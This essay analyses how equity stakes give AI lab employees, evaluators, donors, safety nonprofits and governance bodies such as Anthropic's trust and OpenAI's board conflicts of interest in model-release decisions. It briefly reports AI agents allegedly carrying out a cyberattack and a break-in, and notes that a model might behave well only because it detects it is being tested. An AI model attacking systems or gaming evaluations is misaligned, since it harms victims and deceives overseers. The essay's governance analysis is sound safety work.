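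Outsiders can check some smaller dangers. In September 2026, a coalition of AI researchers said it had found evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind a cyberattack on a popular software service in May, Hindustan Times reported. That kind of investigation can't establish the chance of extinction. Independent experts also know less than employees about unreleased models, and some have built careers on an alarmed or calm view of the risk.

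The severity of an evaluator's conflict doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the risk. A 10% chance of extinction means 830 million expected deaths and a 0.1% chance means 8.3 million, and either is enough to make the conflict severe. The estimate matters far more in deciding whether to build advanced AI at all. With γ at 2 and no health benefits, Jones's planner would reject a 10% risk but accept a 0.1% risk.

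### Very small chances of enormous harm

Multiplying a probability by a number of deaths can mislead when the probability is too small to estimate. Suppose someone claims that a billing engineer's choice of database has a one in ten billion chance of contributing to human extinction. That comes to 0.83 expected deaths, or about 1,000 if we also count ten trillion people who might live in the future. By this reasoning, lives depend on almost every decision at an AI company, and everyone who owns a share has a severe conflict of interest. But nobody can tell one in ten billion from one in ten trillion, or say whether a different database would make extinction more or less likely.

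This objection doesn't apply to a risk of 10% or even 1%, which is larger than many risks people insure against. It has some force for the one-in-a-million risk that a single evaluator might control, because an evaluator could fairly say that such a risk is too small and uncertain to guide anyone's conscience.

A rule, however, covers everyone in the same position. If 100 people at AI companies each make ten such decisions a year, the combined risk is about 0.1% a year, ten times the British limit for a member of the public. Legislators ban drunk driving on similar grounds. They do not have to prove that any particular trip would have killed someone, but they do need to know how drinking causes crashes. It is equally clear how an evaluator could contribute to a disaster by passing a model that can help build a biological weapon, while there is no comparable route from the billing engineer's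 database.

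## Removing the stake: cash pay, selling and giving away

An evaluator paid only in cash doesn't lose money on shares when a model fails a test. In 2024 a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed that AI companies pay all their risk evaluators this way. The writer complained that nearly everyone whose job was to raise the alarm stood to lose a huge sum by doing so, and thought the companies could easily avoid this.

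Paying an evaluator in cash instead of equity removes only one of her interests. She would still want a promotion and her colleagues' approval, and would still need the company to pay her salary.

### Whether owning shares makes a warning more credible

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had already suggested something similar, and he replied with the strongest objection he knew, which is that people take a warning more seriously when it costs the person who gives it money. If an evaluator with $10 million in shares tries to stop a release worth 5% of the company's value, she stands to lose $500,000. The same warning from someone without shares is less convincing. Separate pay might also make colleagues trust evaluators less. Staff may respect an expensive verdict from people they see as ordinary employees, but dismiss it if the evaluators seem to belong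 to a rival camp.

One reply was that a risk estimate shouldn't depend on such signals. Evaluators should estimate the danger as objectively as they can, and the company should then follow the plan it made in advance for that level of danger. If managers listen only to evaluators who seem loyal or are visibly losing money, the safety process is broken. Greenblatt agreed, but he didn't expect AI companies to have a process that worked so well. He still favoured cash pay, and thought the case for equity would be good only if evaluators were incorruptible.

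His objection also covers only the warnings that evaluators give, and owning a stake may make them warn less often. Suppose evaluators with shares warn about six of every ten dangerous models and managers act on 80% of the warnings, which stops 4.8 of the ten on average. If evaluators paid in cash warned about nine and managers acted on only 60% of the warnings, 5.4 would be stopped. Nobody has measured these rates, so the comparison could go the other way. But most tests end in a release, and a reassuring result is less convincing when the evaluator profits from it.

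The effect may also depend on the audience. Inside the company, an evaluator who holds equity can tell her colleagues that a delay will cost her money too. People outside often can't tell which decision would make the company richer, and many think AI companies warn about extinction because it is good for business. Outsiders therefore have more reason to trust someone who plainly has nothing to gain.

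### What cash pay would cost, and who would get it

In the 2024 discussion, one participant estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI labs are paid $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. On that estimate, replacing the equity with cash would cost roughly $600,000 a year per person, or $60 million a year for 100 evaluators. Anthropic could easily afford this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

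Cash pay might cost the evaluators more than it costs the company. Somebody who received $600,000 of Anthropic shares at $1.30 each in 2024 would have had about $38 million at the offering price of $83, while a colleague who took cash would still have had $600,000. The exchange would have been fair at the time, but few people would volunteer to be evaluators after seeing the result. The listing makes this less of a problem, because a company already valued at about $1.5 trillion is unlikely to grow 60-fold again and both sides can look up the share price.

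Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then award them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone without savings, and an evaluator who is short of money is easier to pressure. It would also work badly for the most important warnings. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and if the company heeds a warning and nothing happens, the evaluator can't easily prove that there would have been a disaster.

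Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Testers clearly do, but a researcher who trains models may be the first to notice a danger, and some people in the discussion wanted all technical staff to give up equity. A narrow rule also makes changing jobs awkward, since a researcher who moved into testing would have to give up future share grants. And if the rule exempts the chief executive, it protects the test report but not the decision that follows. At Anthropic, that decision may rest with a man whose shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price.

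No leading lab appears to have adopted the idea for its own staff, but Anthropic has accepted the principle for outside reviewers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous models, calls for independent reviewers with no financial interest in the company, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* It is hard to see why a small stake should disqualify an outside reviewer when a much larger one doesn't disqualify the employee whose work is under review.

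### Joe Carlsmith's decision to take equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he led a team that studied AI risk. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. He thought this might be the best way for him to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI. He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, and thought his own work there could be worthwhile even if it didn't.

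Carlsmith had considered how the job might distort his views. He planned to arrange his spending so that he could comfortably leave or see his equity lose its value, and to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic's staff. He had also agreed with the company that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his own work there. If that freedom proved too limited, he would treat it as a strong reason to resign. He still saw "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

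These precautions ensure that he can afford to resign. They do less to reduce the attraction of the money, because a person who lives modestly can still want $10 million.

The writer who had proposed cash pay then asked him why he was comfortable taking equity when his own work might one day suggest that further training was unsafe. He answered that the conflict was real and that refusing the equity would largely remove it, but that the amount was too large to turn down casually. He might donate much of it, and he also cared about his own security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider if his role or the situation changed. He noted that he would have a conflict even before any of it vested, because of what he would receive by staying.

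He also saw a problem with asking safety staff to refuse equity voluntarily. Unless the company offers cash instead, they would take a pay cut of about two thirds on the 2024 estimate, and good researchers who care about both safety and money might choose to work on making models more powerful. This is a strong argument against relying on personal sacrifice, but not against the original proposal, under which the company would make up the difference.

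Waiting to decide also has drawbacks, because his stake will probably be larger by the time his role becomes more important, and he will have had longer to get used to owning it. He could reduce this problem by specifying now which responsibilities would make him sell.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the rules for medical research

Medicine has gone further in keeping people with a stake away from risky decisions, partly because of a death in 1999. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. He volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial testing the safety of a gene therapy intended for babies with a severe form of the disorder. He died four days after doctors infused him with a modified virus.

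James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded Genovo, a company that helped fund the institute and had rights to its discoveries. Wilson and the university both owned shares in Genovo. When another company bought it in 2000, Wilson reportedly received stock worth about $13.5 million, which is less than a third of what the average Anthropic employee's holding was worth at the offering price.

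The US Food and Drug Administration found serious failures in the trial. The researchers had treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level was too high under the trial's rules, and the consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after similar treatment. Nobody proved that money had caused any of this, and Wilson denied that it had influenced him.

In 2001 a task force of the Association of American Medical Colleges recommended that institutions by default bar anyone with a significant financial interest in a study of human subjects from conducting it, unless the researcher shows compelling reasons for an exception, for example that nobody else can safely perform a procedure. It counted any shares in an unlisted company as a significant interest. Federal rules are looser and mostly require institutions to identify and manage conflicts.

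At an AI company today, a critic has to show that an evaluator's shares are a problem. The medical rule would instead presume that they are, so the evaluator or her employer would have to show why somebody without shares can't do the work.

But the rule was written for universities, and an AI lab is more like a drug company. Drug companies also pay their own scientists in shares. Medicine tolerates this partly because outside doctors usually run the trials and a regulator must approve a drug before it is sold. No US regulator has to approve an AI model before its release. A university can also hand a study to another professor, but few people outside an AI lab understand its unreleased models. If labs could exempt everyone with rare knowledge, the exception might cover most evaluators.

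An evaluator who sells her shares in Anthropic still works for the company, so she lacks the independent employer that a professor selling drug company shares would have.

The case for strict rules is in one respect stronger for AI than for medical trials, because people exposed to an AI model haven't agreed to the exposure. Gelsinger agreed to take part in his trial, although the researchers withheld information he should have had.

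### Selling early and blind trusts

A switch to cash pay affects only future grants. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 would still own her old shares and would have to sell them to remove the conflict. The lock-up prevents her from selling them all at once, and she can't sell unvested shares. The company would have to buy those out or replace them with cash payments on the dates they would have vested.

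US law generally bars federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, so many sell shares when they take office. A certificate of divestiture lets them postpone the tax on their gains if they move the money into government bonds or diversified funds. AI lab employees who sell shares to avoid a conflict can't postpone the tax this way.

An evaluator who wants to sell should commit to a schedule before she knows any test results. Anthropic's compulsory trading plans would let her do this, though they don't require anyone to sell. Mint reports that Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to some Anthropic employees, thinks the plans may also make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with staff. That would be useful if the information were about a dangerous model.

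An employee who sells her company's shares and buys a broad stock market fund still has some exposure to AI, because the fund holds Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, but her remaining conflict is much smaller. If Anthropic made up 2% of the fund and its shares fell by 10%, an investor with $10 million in the fund would lose $20,000, compared with $1 million if she held only Anthropic shares.

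Someone who doesn't want to sell her shares can put them in a blind trust, where an independent trustee manages them without telling her what the trust holds. This removes the conflict of interest only once the trustee has replaced the shares with assets she doesn't know about. Until then, an evaluator who puts $10 million of Anthropic shares into the trust knows what it holds and what a failed test could cost her. Under US ethics rules, an official still has a conflict over shares placed in a blind trust until the trustee reports having sold all or nearly all of them.

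An evaluator could instruct the trustee to sell everything within 90 days, but it would be the sale that removes the conflict, and she could arrange that without a trust.

Selling shares can also mean giving up votes. Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Before he joined the company himself, he explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* why she had no immediate plan to sell or donate all her equity. He said that the decision was hers, that giving up her votes could affect how the company was run, and that selling or donating wouldn't do much about his own conflict because he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to her. The last reason is persuasive for a spouse, but an ordinary evaluator's shares carry few votes and may be her largest financial interest.

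### Promises to give the shares away

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Together, the pledges would be worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that they aren't binding. Each founder planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing, only about 1.4% of their holding. At $83 a share, that would have raised about $280 million per founder.

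Anthropic's founders jointly own a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Mint reports that each founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing a say in how to vote the special share. A founder could therefore give up nearly all financial interest in the company and keep power over it, so the worry about losing votes is a weak reason for the founders to delay their gifts.

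Other employees can pledge shares too, and about half of them do, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that for each share an employee donates, the company gives three to charity if the employee has been there a long time and one if the employee is newer. The article cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company could contribute about $53 billion.

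These amounts depend on the share price and on people keeping their promises. Ben Morton Wright, a philanthropy consultant, told Spear's for *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* that he was "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed". Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so it is too early to say they have failed to give.

OpenAI's staff have had less freedom to donate. In November 2025 the company let current and former employees give vested equity to charity, about 18 months later than expected, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Each unit was then worth about $483, up from $430 in a recent tender offer. Storyboard18 attributes part of the increase to the restructuring, which reduced the nonprofit's claim on future profits, so some of the extra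 value employees could donate came at the nonprofit's expense.

Many donors use a donor-advised fund. They give shares to a charity that runs the fund, usually receive a tax deduction straight away, and later recommend which organisations should get the money. They can't take the gift back, but US law sets no general deadline for passing it on. Until the fund sells the shares, the donor still has a reason to care about Anthropic's share price, because a higher price means more money for the charities they favour.

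### Whether a donor still has a conflict

The table shows who loses if an employee starts with $10 million in Anthropic shares and the price falls by 10%. It ignores tax and assumes the employee keeps any pledge.

| What the employee does | Employee's loss | Loss to the employee's charities |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the shares | $1 million | nothing |
| Puts them in a blind trust that hasn't sold them | $1 million | nothing |
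| Pledges half, with a three-for-one match | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Gives them all, unmatched, to a fund that keeps them | nothing | $1 million |
| Sells them and gives away the cash | nothing | nothing |

Irrevocably donating all the shares removes the most worrying motive, because the employee can't spend the gains from a careless release on themselves. A donor may also care about strangers, including those a model might harm.

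But the donor still wants the shares to rise, and the company's match strengthens that wish. In the third row, the employee's personal loss has halved, but the combined loss to the employee and the charities has risen from $1 million to $2.5 million. If the charities can save a life for $5,000, losing $2 million means they save 400 fewer people. A conscientious person might find that harder to accept than losing their own money.

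An impartial donor would also count the people at risk from the model. Delaying a release might lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which would save about 8,300 lives on average, so the delay would be justified even if it meant not saving the 400. But the 400 comes from simple arithmetic, whereas the one in a million is a guess, and a donor who hopes to save those 400 people has a respectable motive for concluding that the guess is too high. The agents in the valuation experiment were biased towards their clients even when they earned nothing from a client's success, so planning to give the money away may do little to prevent bias.

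In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity argued that they would have about 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed if they owned no shares. Their reason was that colleagues with similar values had pledged vastly more to similar causes. If that is right, an evaluator paid in cash would still have a charitable interest in the company's success. If she cares about malaria, for example, she would know that her colleagues' shares might pay for millions of bed nets.

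The employee also thought that the social pressure of living and working among like-minded people was a much greater source of bias than equity, and couldn't recall ever thinking about equity when arguing for something that would cost Anthropic money. Another participant replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the experiments on bias support this. The employee may well be right about social pressure, but that is a reason to address it as well as equity, and a company can change how it pays people more easily than whom they socialize with.

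Donors also gain influence. Anthropic's employees hold special shares with votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz says these votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. That may encourage generosity, but it also gives donors more say in the company than colleagues who keep their money. Being able to direct $20 million to good causes also brings status, a private benefit even for someone who spends none of the money on themselves.

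### Safety organisations that expect the money

Some of these donations are likely to go to AI safety research, and some of the nonprofits that do this research also investigate AI companies. Transformer reports that Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, pointed out that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review it from outside. A reviewer could meet the policy's requirement by owning no Anthropic shares and still depend on donations from people who own them.

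Suppose Anthropic employees give a nonprofit $6 million of its $10 million budget in shares. If the nonprofit publishes a report that lowers the share price by 10%, and the donors still give the same number of shares, it loses $600,000. If the report makes them angry enough to stop giving, it loses the whole $6 million. So the nonprofit has more to fear from offending its donors than from lowering the share price, and it might choose gentler topics even if no donor asks it to.

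Some critics expect donors to avoid organisations that oppose their employer. Transformer quotes a prediction that they will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and thinks groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, are unlikely to receive much. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused the funder Coefficient Giving of refusing to support her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone doesn't show this, since a funder may simply think that a campaign won't work. (Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses.)

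Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna put it in Forbes India's *Change agents*. They no longer profit from it personally. But if the vehicle has kept the shares, the money available for their causes still rises and falls with Anthropic's value, as it does for an employee whose donor-advised fund keeps the shares.

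The Hugging Face break-in shows how few funders support this work. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate its agents, including Redwood Research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which is funded by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Most of Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, and Forbes India reported that neither the couple nor their foundation owned any of OpenAI, so the grant gave Redwood no obvious reason to favor OpenAI. If anything, a funder with Anthropic shares might welcome criticism of a rival. Nothing suggests that this incentive affected the investigation.

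The dependence could soon become much greater. KSL reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. The Anthropic founders' pledges alone are worth 14 times as much at the offering price. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, though Stan notes that this estimate depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Even before they receive any of this money, safety organisations that hire staff in the hope of getting it will have a reason to want AI companies to do well.

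Refusing the donations would leave many of these organisations with less money to examine increasingly powerful models, and governments may not replace the lost funding. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares first and giving several years of funding in cash, through a fund whose managers own no AI shares and choose the recipients. A nonprofit with five years of funding could then publish a damaging report about Anthropic and still pay its staff, though it would have to consider who would fund it after that.

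## Keeping the stake and limiting what it can influence

Most AI lab employees will probably keep their shares, so companies and governments have also looked for ways to stop those shares from affecting safety decisions. These remedies matter most when a safety decision would cost employees a lot of money. Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic finds a serious flaw in a new model, and delaying the release to fix it would cut the company's value by 5%. At the offering price, employees would together lose about $11.6 billion on paper, and each of the seven founders would lose about $1 billion.

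### Telling people about the stake

The easiest remedy is disclosure. An employee who owns $10 million of the company's shares could say so in any test report they write, and readers could then allow for possible bias.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked volunteers to estimate the money in several jars of coins, seen only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined each jar closely suggested a figure. The volunteers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the volunteer was accurate, but others earned more when the volunteer guessed high.

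Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers with a reason to exaggerate suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. The estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average guess was about $18, compared with $17 among those who didn't know, so disclosure helped the advisers and hurt the estimators it was meant to protect.

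The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel that they have given fair warning and that the listener is now responsible for being careful. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in estimates of house prices.

Disclosure can also make biased advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advisers less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow their advice, since refusing might look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. But Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely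 to avoid it if they would have to disclose it.

These were short experiments with small sums, and a professional evaluator has a reputation to protect. But disclosure may work even less well at an AI company. An evaluator's colleagues already know that nearly everyone owns shares, so they learn almost nothing from a disclosure. Outsiders can subtract a few dollars from an inflated estimate, but it is unclear how they should adjust a statement that a model is safe.

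Disclosure is still useful because nobody can manage a conflict they don't know about. The public learned the size of Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI only when a lawyer asked him about it in court. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, since a delay would still cost Anthropic's employees $11.6 billion.

### Stepping out of the decision

Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. It works well when somebody else can decide. If OpenAI is negotiating with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Brockman owns shares, he can leave the negotiation to his colleagues.

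Recusal works badly for decisions about releasing a model, because the colleagues who would decide instead own shares in the same company. Hill estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's employees hold stakes worth more than $1 million each. If Anthropic excluded all of them from safety decisions, only about 200 people would be left. Most would presumably be recent hires, who know the least about its models and have unvested stock grants of their own.

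Recusal by senior staff can also make things worse. If Dario Amodei recused himself from a release decision, it would probably pass to an executive who owns shares, reports to him and knows what he wants.

The US Supreme Court faced the same problem in *United States v. Will* (1980), when it had to rule on the pay of federal judges, including its own members. It applied the "rule of necessity", which lets judges hear a case despite a conflict of interest if every other judge would have the same conflict. AI companies can't rely on this argument as easily, because they could give the final decision to people outside the company.

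The obvious place to find such people is a company's board, if its directors own no shares. OpenAI's independent directors held no equity when Altman described them to Congress in 2023. At Anthropic, the rules on who could sell shares on the first day of trading covered directors who are not founders, which suggests that at least some of them own shares. Recusal could work for a board with enough directors who have no stake in the company, but not for the staff who inform the board.

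### What OpenAI's directors may consider

As a condition of not opposing OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required a rule that the company's directors may consider only its mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI put the rule in its certificate of incorporation, which sets out how the company is governed. The rule applies to the board and to everything done by the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit.

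If delaying a model would cut the value of an $852 billion company by 5%, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could count the $43 billion loss as a reason to release the model. OpenAI's founding document forbids its directors from doing so. This rule also helps a director who wants to delay, because shareholders can hardly complain that the director ignored their interests when the document required it.

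The two attorneys general enforce the rule. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, which organised the open letter against the restructuring, describes their powers. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet the attorneys general twice a year, and the company's senior executives at least every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would reduce the nonprofit's rights, and pay for experts to help the attorneys general assess it. If the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could take legal action.

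To win, however, they would need evidence of what the directors were thinking. A director who wants to protect the share price can say that a quick release serves the mission because a rival would be less careful, and may sincerely believe it. Not For Private Gain therefore called for the committee to record its reasons at the time of each important decision.

The rule also leaves out decisions that affect safety less directly. Not For Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. OpenAI's directors could approve a campaign against a law requiring safety tests because the tests would be expensive, even though they couldn't skip a test for the same reason. A successful campaign might affect more models than any one release decision.

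The rule also does not bind the employees who do most of the work. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit's committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own standards, but it has to learn about the problem first. Its members are part-time directors overseeing thousands of employees, most of whom probably own shares.

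The committee has become somewhat more independent. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to find a second nonprofit director who does not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

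Even a director who owns no equity and serves only the nonprofit has to ignore what a delay would cost the nonprofit. It owns 26% of OpenAI, so a 5% fall in OpenAI's value would reduce the value of its stake by about $11 billion. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit's warrant, which pays out only if OpenAI grows fast enough, also gives it a reason to favour speed.

Shareholders also have some power over the company's directors. They can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period by a two-thirds vote. Because the nonprofit holds 26%, such a vote is hard to win without its support, but not impossible.

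The rule might not survive OpenAI's own listing. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement, should the structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. The attorneys general could refuse, but they agreed to the removal of the profit cap in 2025, when investors were also demanding a change, and the pressure would be greater if a listing depended on their approval.

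### How Anthropic's trust would stop a release

Anthropic relies more on who chooses its directors than on telling them what to consider. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold Class T stock, which pays nothing and exists to elect directors.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Trust-elected directors became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Most accounts give the trust four of the seven seats, but the business ethicist Ewan Kingston says it "kinda" elects a majority, and Mowshowitz notes that one of its seats has more complicated rules.

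The trust cannot simply order Anthropic to keep a model back, at least on most descriptions of its powers. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that it can't dismiss the chief executive directly either. If the trustees thought that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would probably have to act through the board:

1. They would ask the four directors they elect to oppose the release.
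2. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others.
3. The new majority could tell Dario Amodei to delay the release.
4. If he refused, the board could replace him.

This could take weeks, and the trustees would need to know about the danger before the release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to leave such decisions to the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as more powerful, with the ability to stop company decisions, but also as opaque.

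The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee, so a founder with about $20 billion in shares helps choose candidates for the board.

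### What the trustees are paid

The trustees should find it easier than anyone else at Anthropic to accept an $11.6 billion loss, because none of the money would be theirs. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it intends the trust to be an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity in the company, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their service.

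The trustees receive a fee instead of shares. Because the fee stays the same when the share price falls, it gives them no reason to oppose a delay, though a large fee might make them reluctant to lose the position. A stated intention not to own shares reassures outsiders less than a binding ban would, especially a ban that covered spouses and shares bought soon after leaving.

Independence also depends on how trustees are chosen. The founders helped select the first trustees, and Anthropic says the existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Even without bribing anybody, a company with some say in appointments can weaken trustees' independence by favouring candidates who already agree with it.

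Trustees without shares may also care about charities that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health, though nothing suggests that possible donations have influenced him.

Mowshowitz worries instead that the trust seems well suited to overseeing a company but not to judging AI safety. Bernanke can recognise when a board is avoiding a hard question, but he probably can't tell whether a model behaved well because it is safe or because it detected that it was being tested. He would have to rely on experts, many of whom own shares.

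### What the founders control

The founders' special share, Class F, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and in elections for the three directors the trust does not choose. Founder LLC holds the share, and each founder who remains a member of the LLC has one vote on how to use it. While all seven remain, any four can decide. The founders' voting power is far greater than their ownership, since their ordinary shares come to roughly 9% of the company.

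Founders and other shareholders can also abolish the trust. According to NPR, this requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' special share counted towards that majority, the founders could abolish the trust alone. But Mowshowitz and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita describe the founders as acting with employees, which suggests employees' votes matter, perhaps through their Class E shares.

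Tallarita imagines a dispute over whether to spend a couple of months on extra tests of a very advanced model. He told NPR that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". In the example of a 5% fall in value, voting employees would be deciding whether to save themselves and their colleagues $11.6 billion. Class E votes depend mostly on how much stock each employee has pledged to charity, so the people with the most votes might also be trying to protect their donations.

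Abolishing the trust would still be difficult. A single founder could prevent it by refusing to agree, and the public would see Anthropic removing its main safeguard during an argument about safety. But the founders might not have to abolish it. Trustees who know that the founders and staff are united against them may decide not to start a fight they would lose, the way OpenAI's board lost in 2023.

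The current rule protects the trust from outside investors better than the earlier one did. In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Investors now need every founder's agreement to do so.

Protection from investors is also the company's main argument for founder control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may reduce the value of the shares. The founders' special share lets them outvote all other shareholders combined. Without it, a fund that disliked an expensive delay could try to elect directors who would end it.

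This argument is good if the pressure to take risks comes from outside, but shareholders sometimes want more safety than the founders do. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also controls his company through special shares. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue.

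Founder control also can't protect Anthropic from its founders' interests. The NDTV opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* argues that the seven founders are likely to agree with one another because they are close colleagues, and reports that former employees found it hard to contradict the prevailing view of existential risk. That view might make the founders more cautious than most executives. But they also believe that Anthropic should stay ahead of less careful rivals, which gives them a reason to release models quickly, and doing so makes their shares more valuable.

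Even if investors have no votes and can't remove a director, they can put pressure on the company through its staff by selling their shares. Tallarita expects the share price to fall if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits. A lower price would reduce employees' wealth and make new grants less attractive to recruits.

Amodei answered such worries on the day of the listing by promising to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that AI systems are safe. He also said that the company would not give in to business or political pressure. He can keep this promise as long as the other founders support him. The trustees are the only people inside the structure who own no shares and have the authority to object if he breaks it. They do not appear to have removed a director or stopped a release so far.

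The trust should become stronger over time. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which will make a hostile takeover harder. But Anthropic expects the most dangerous period of AI development to come soon, probably while the founders are still in control.

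### Outside auditors and evaluators

Outside reviewers can check a company's safety decisions without owning a stake in it. They may still want to please the company, particularly if it chooses and pays them. In the experiment with professional auditors, imagining that the company had hired them made them more likely to approve its accounts.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random selection of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

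The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to measure than an AI model's safety, and a second team can repeat the measurement. Still, the experiment suggests that banning auditors from owning shares would not be enough on its own. An auditor that earns half its income from one AI company has a strong reason to please that company, even if none of its staff own stock.

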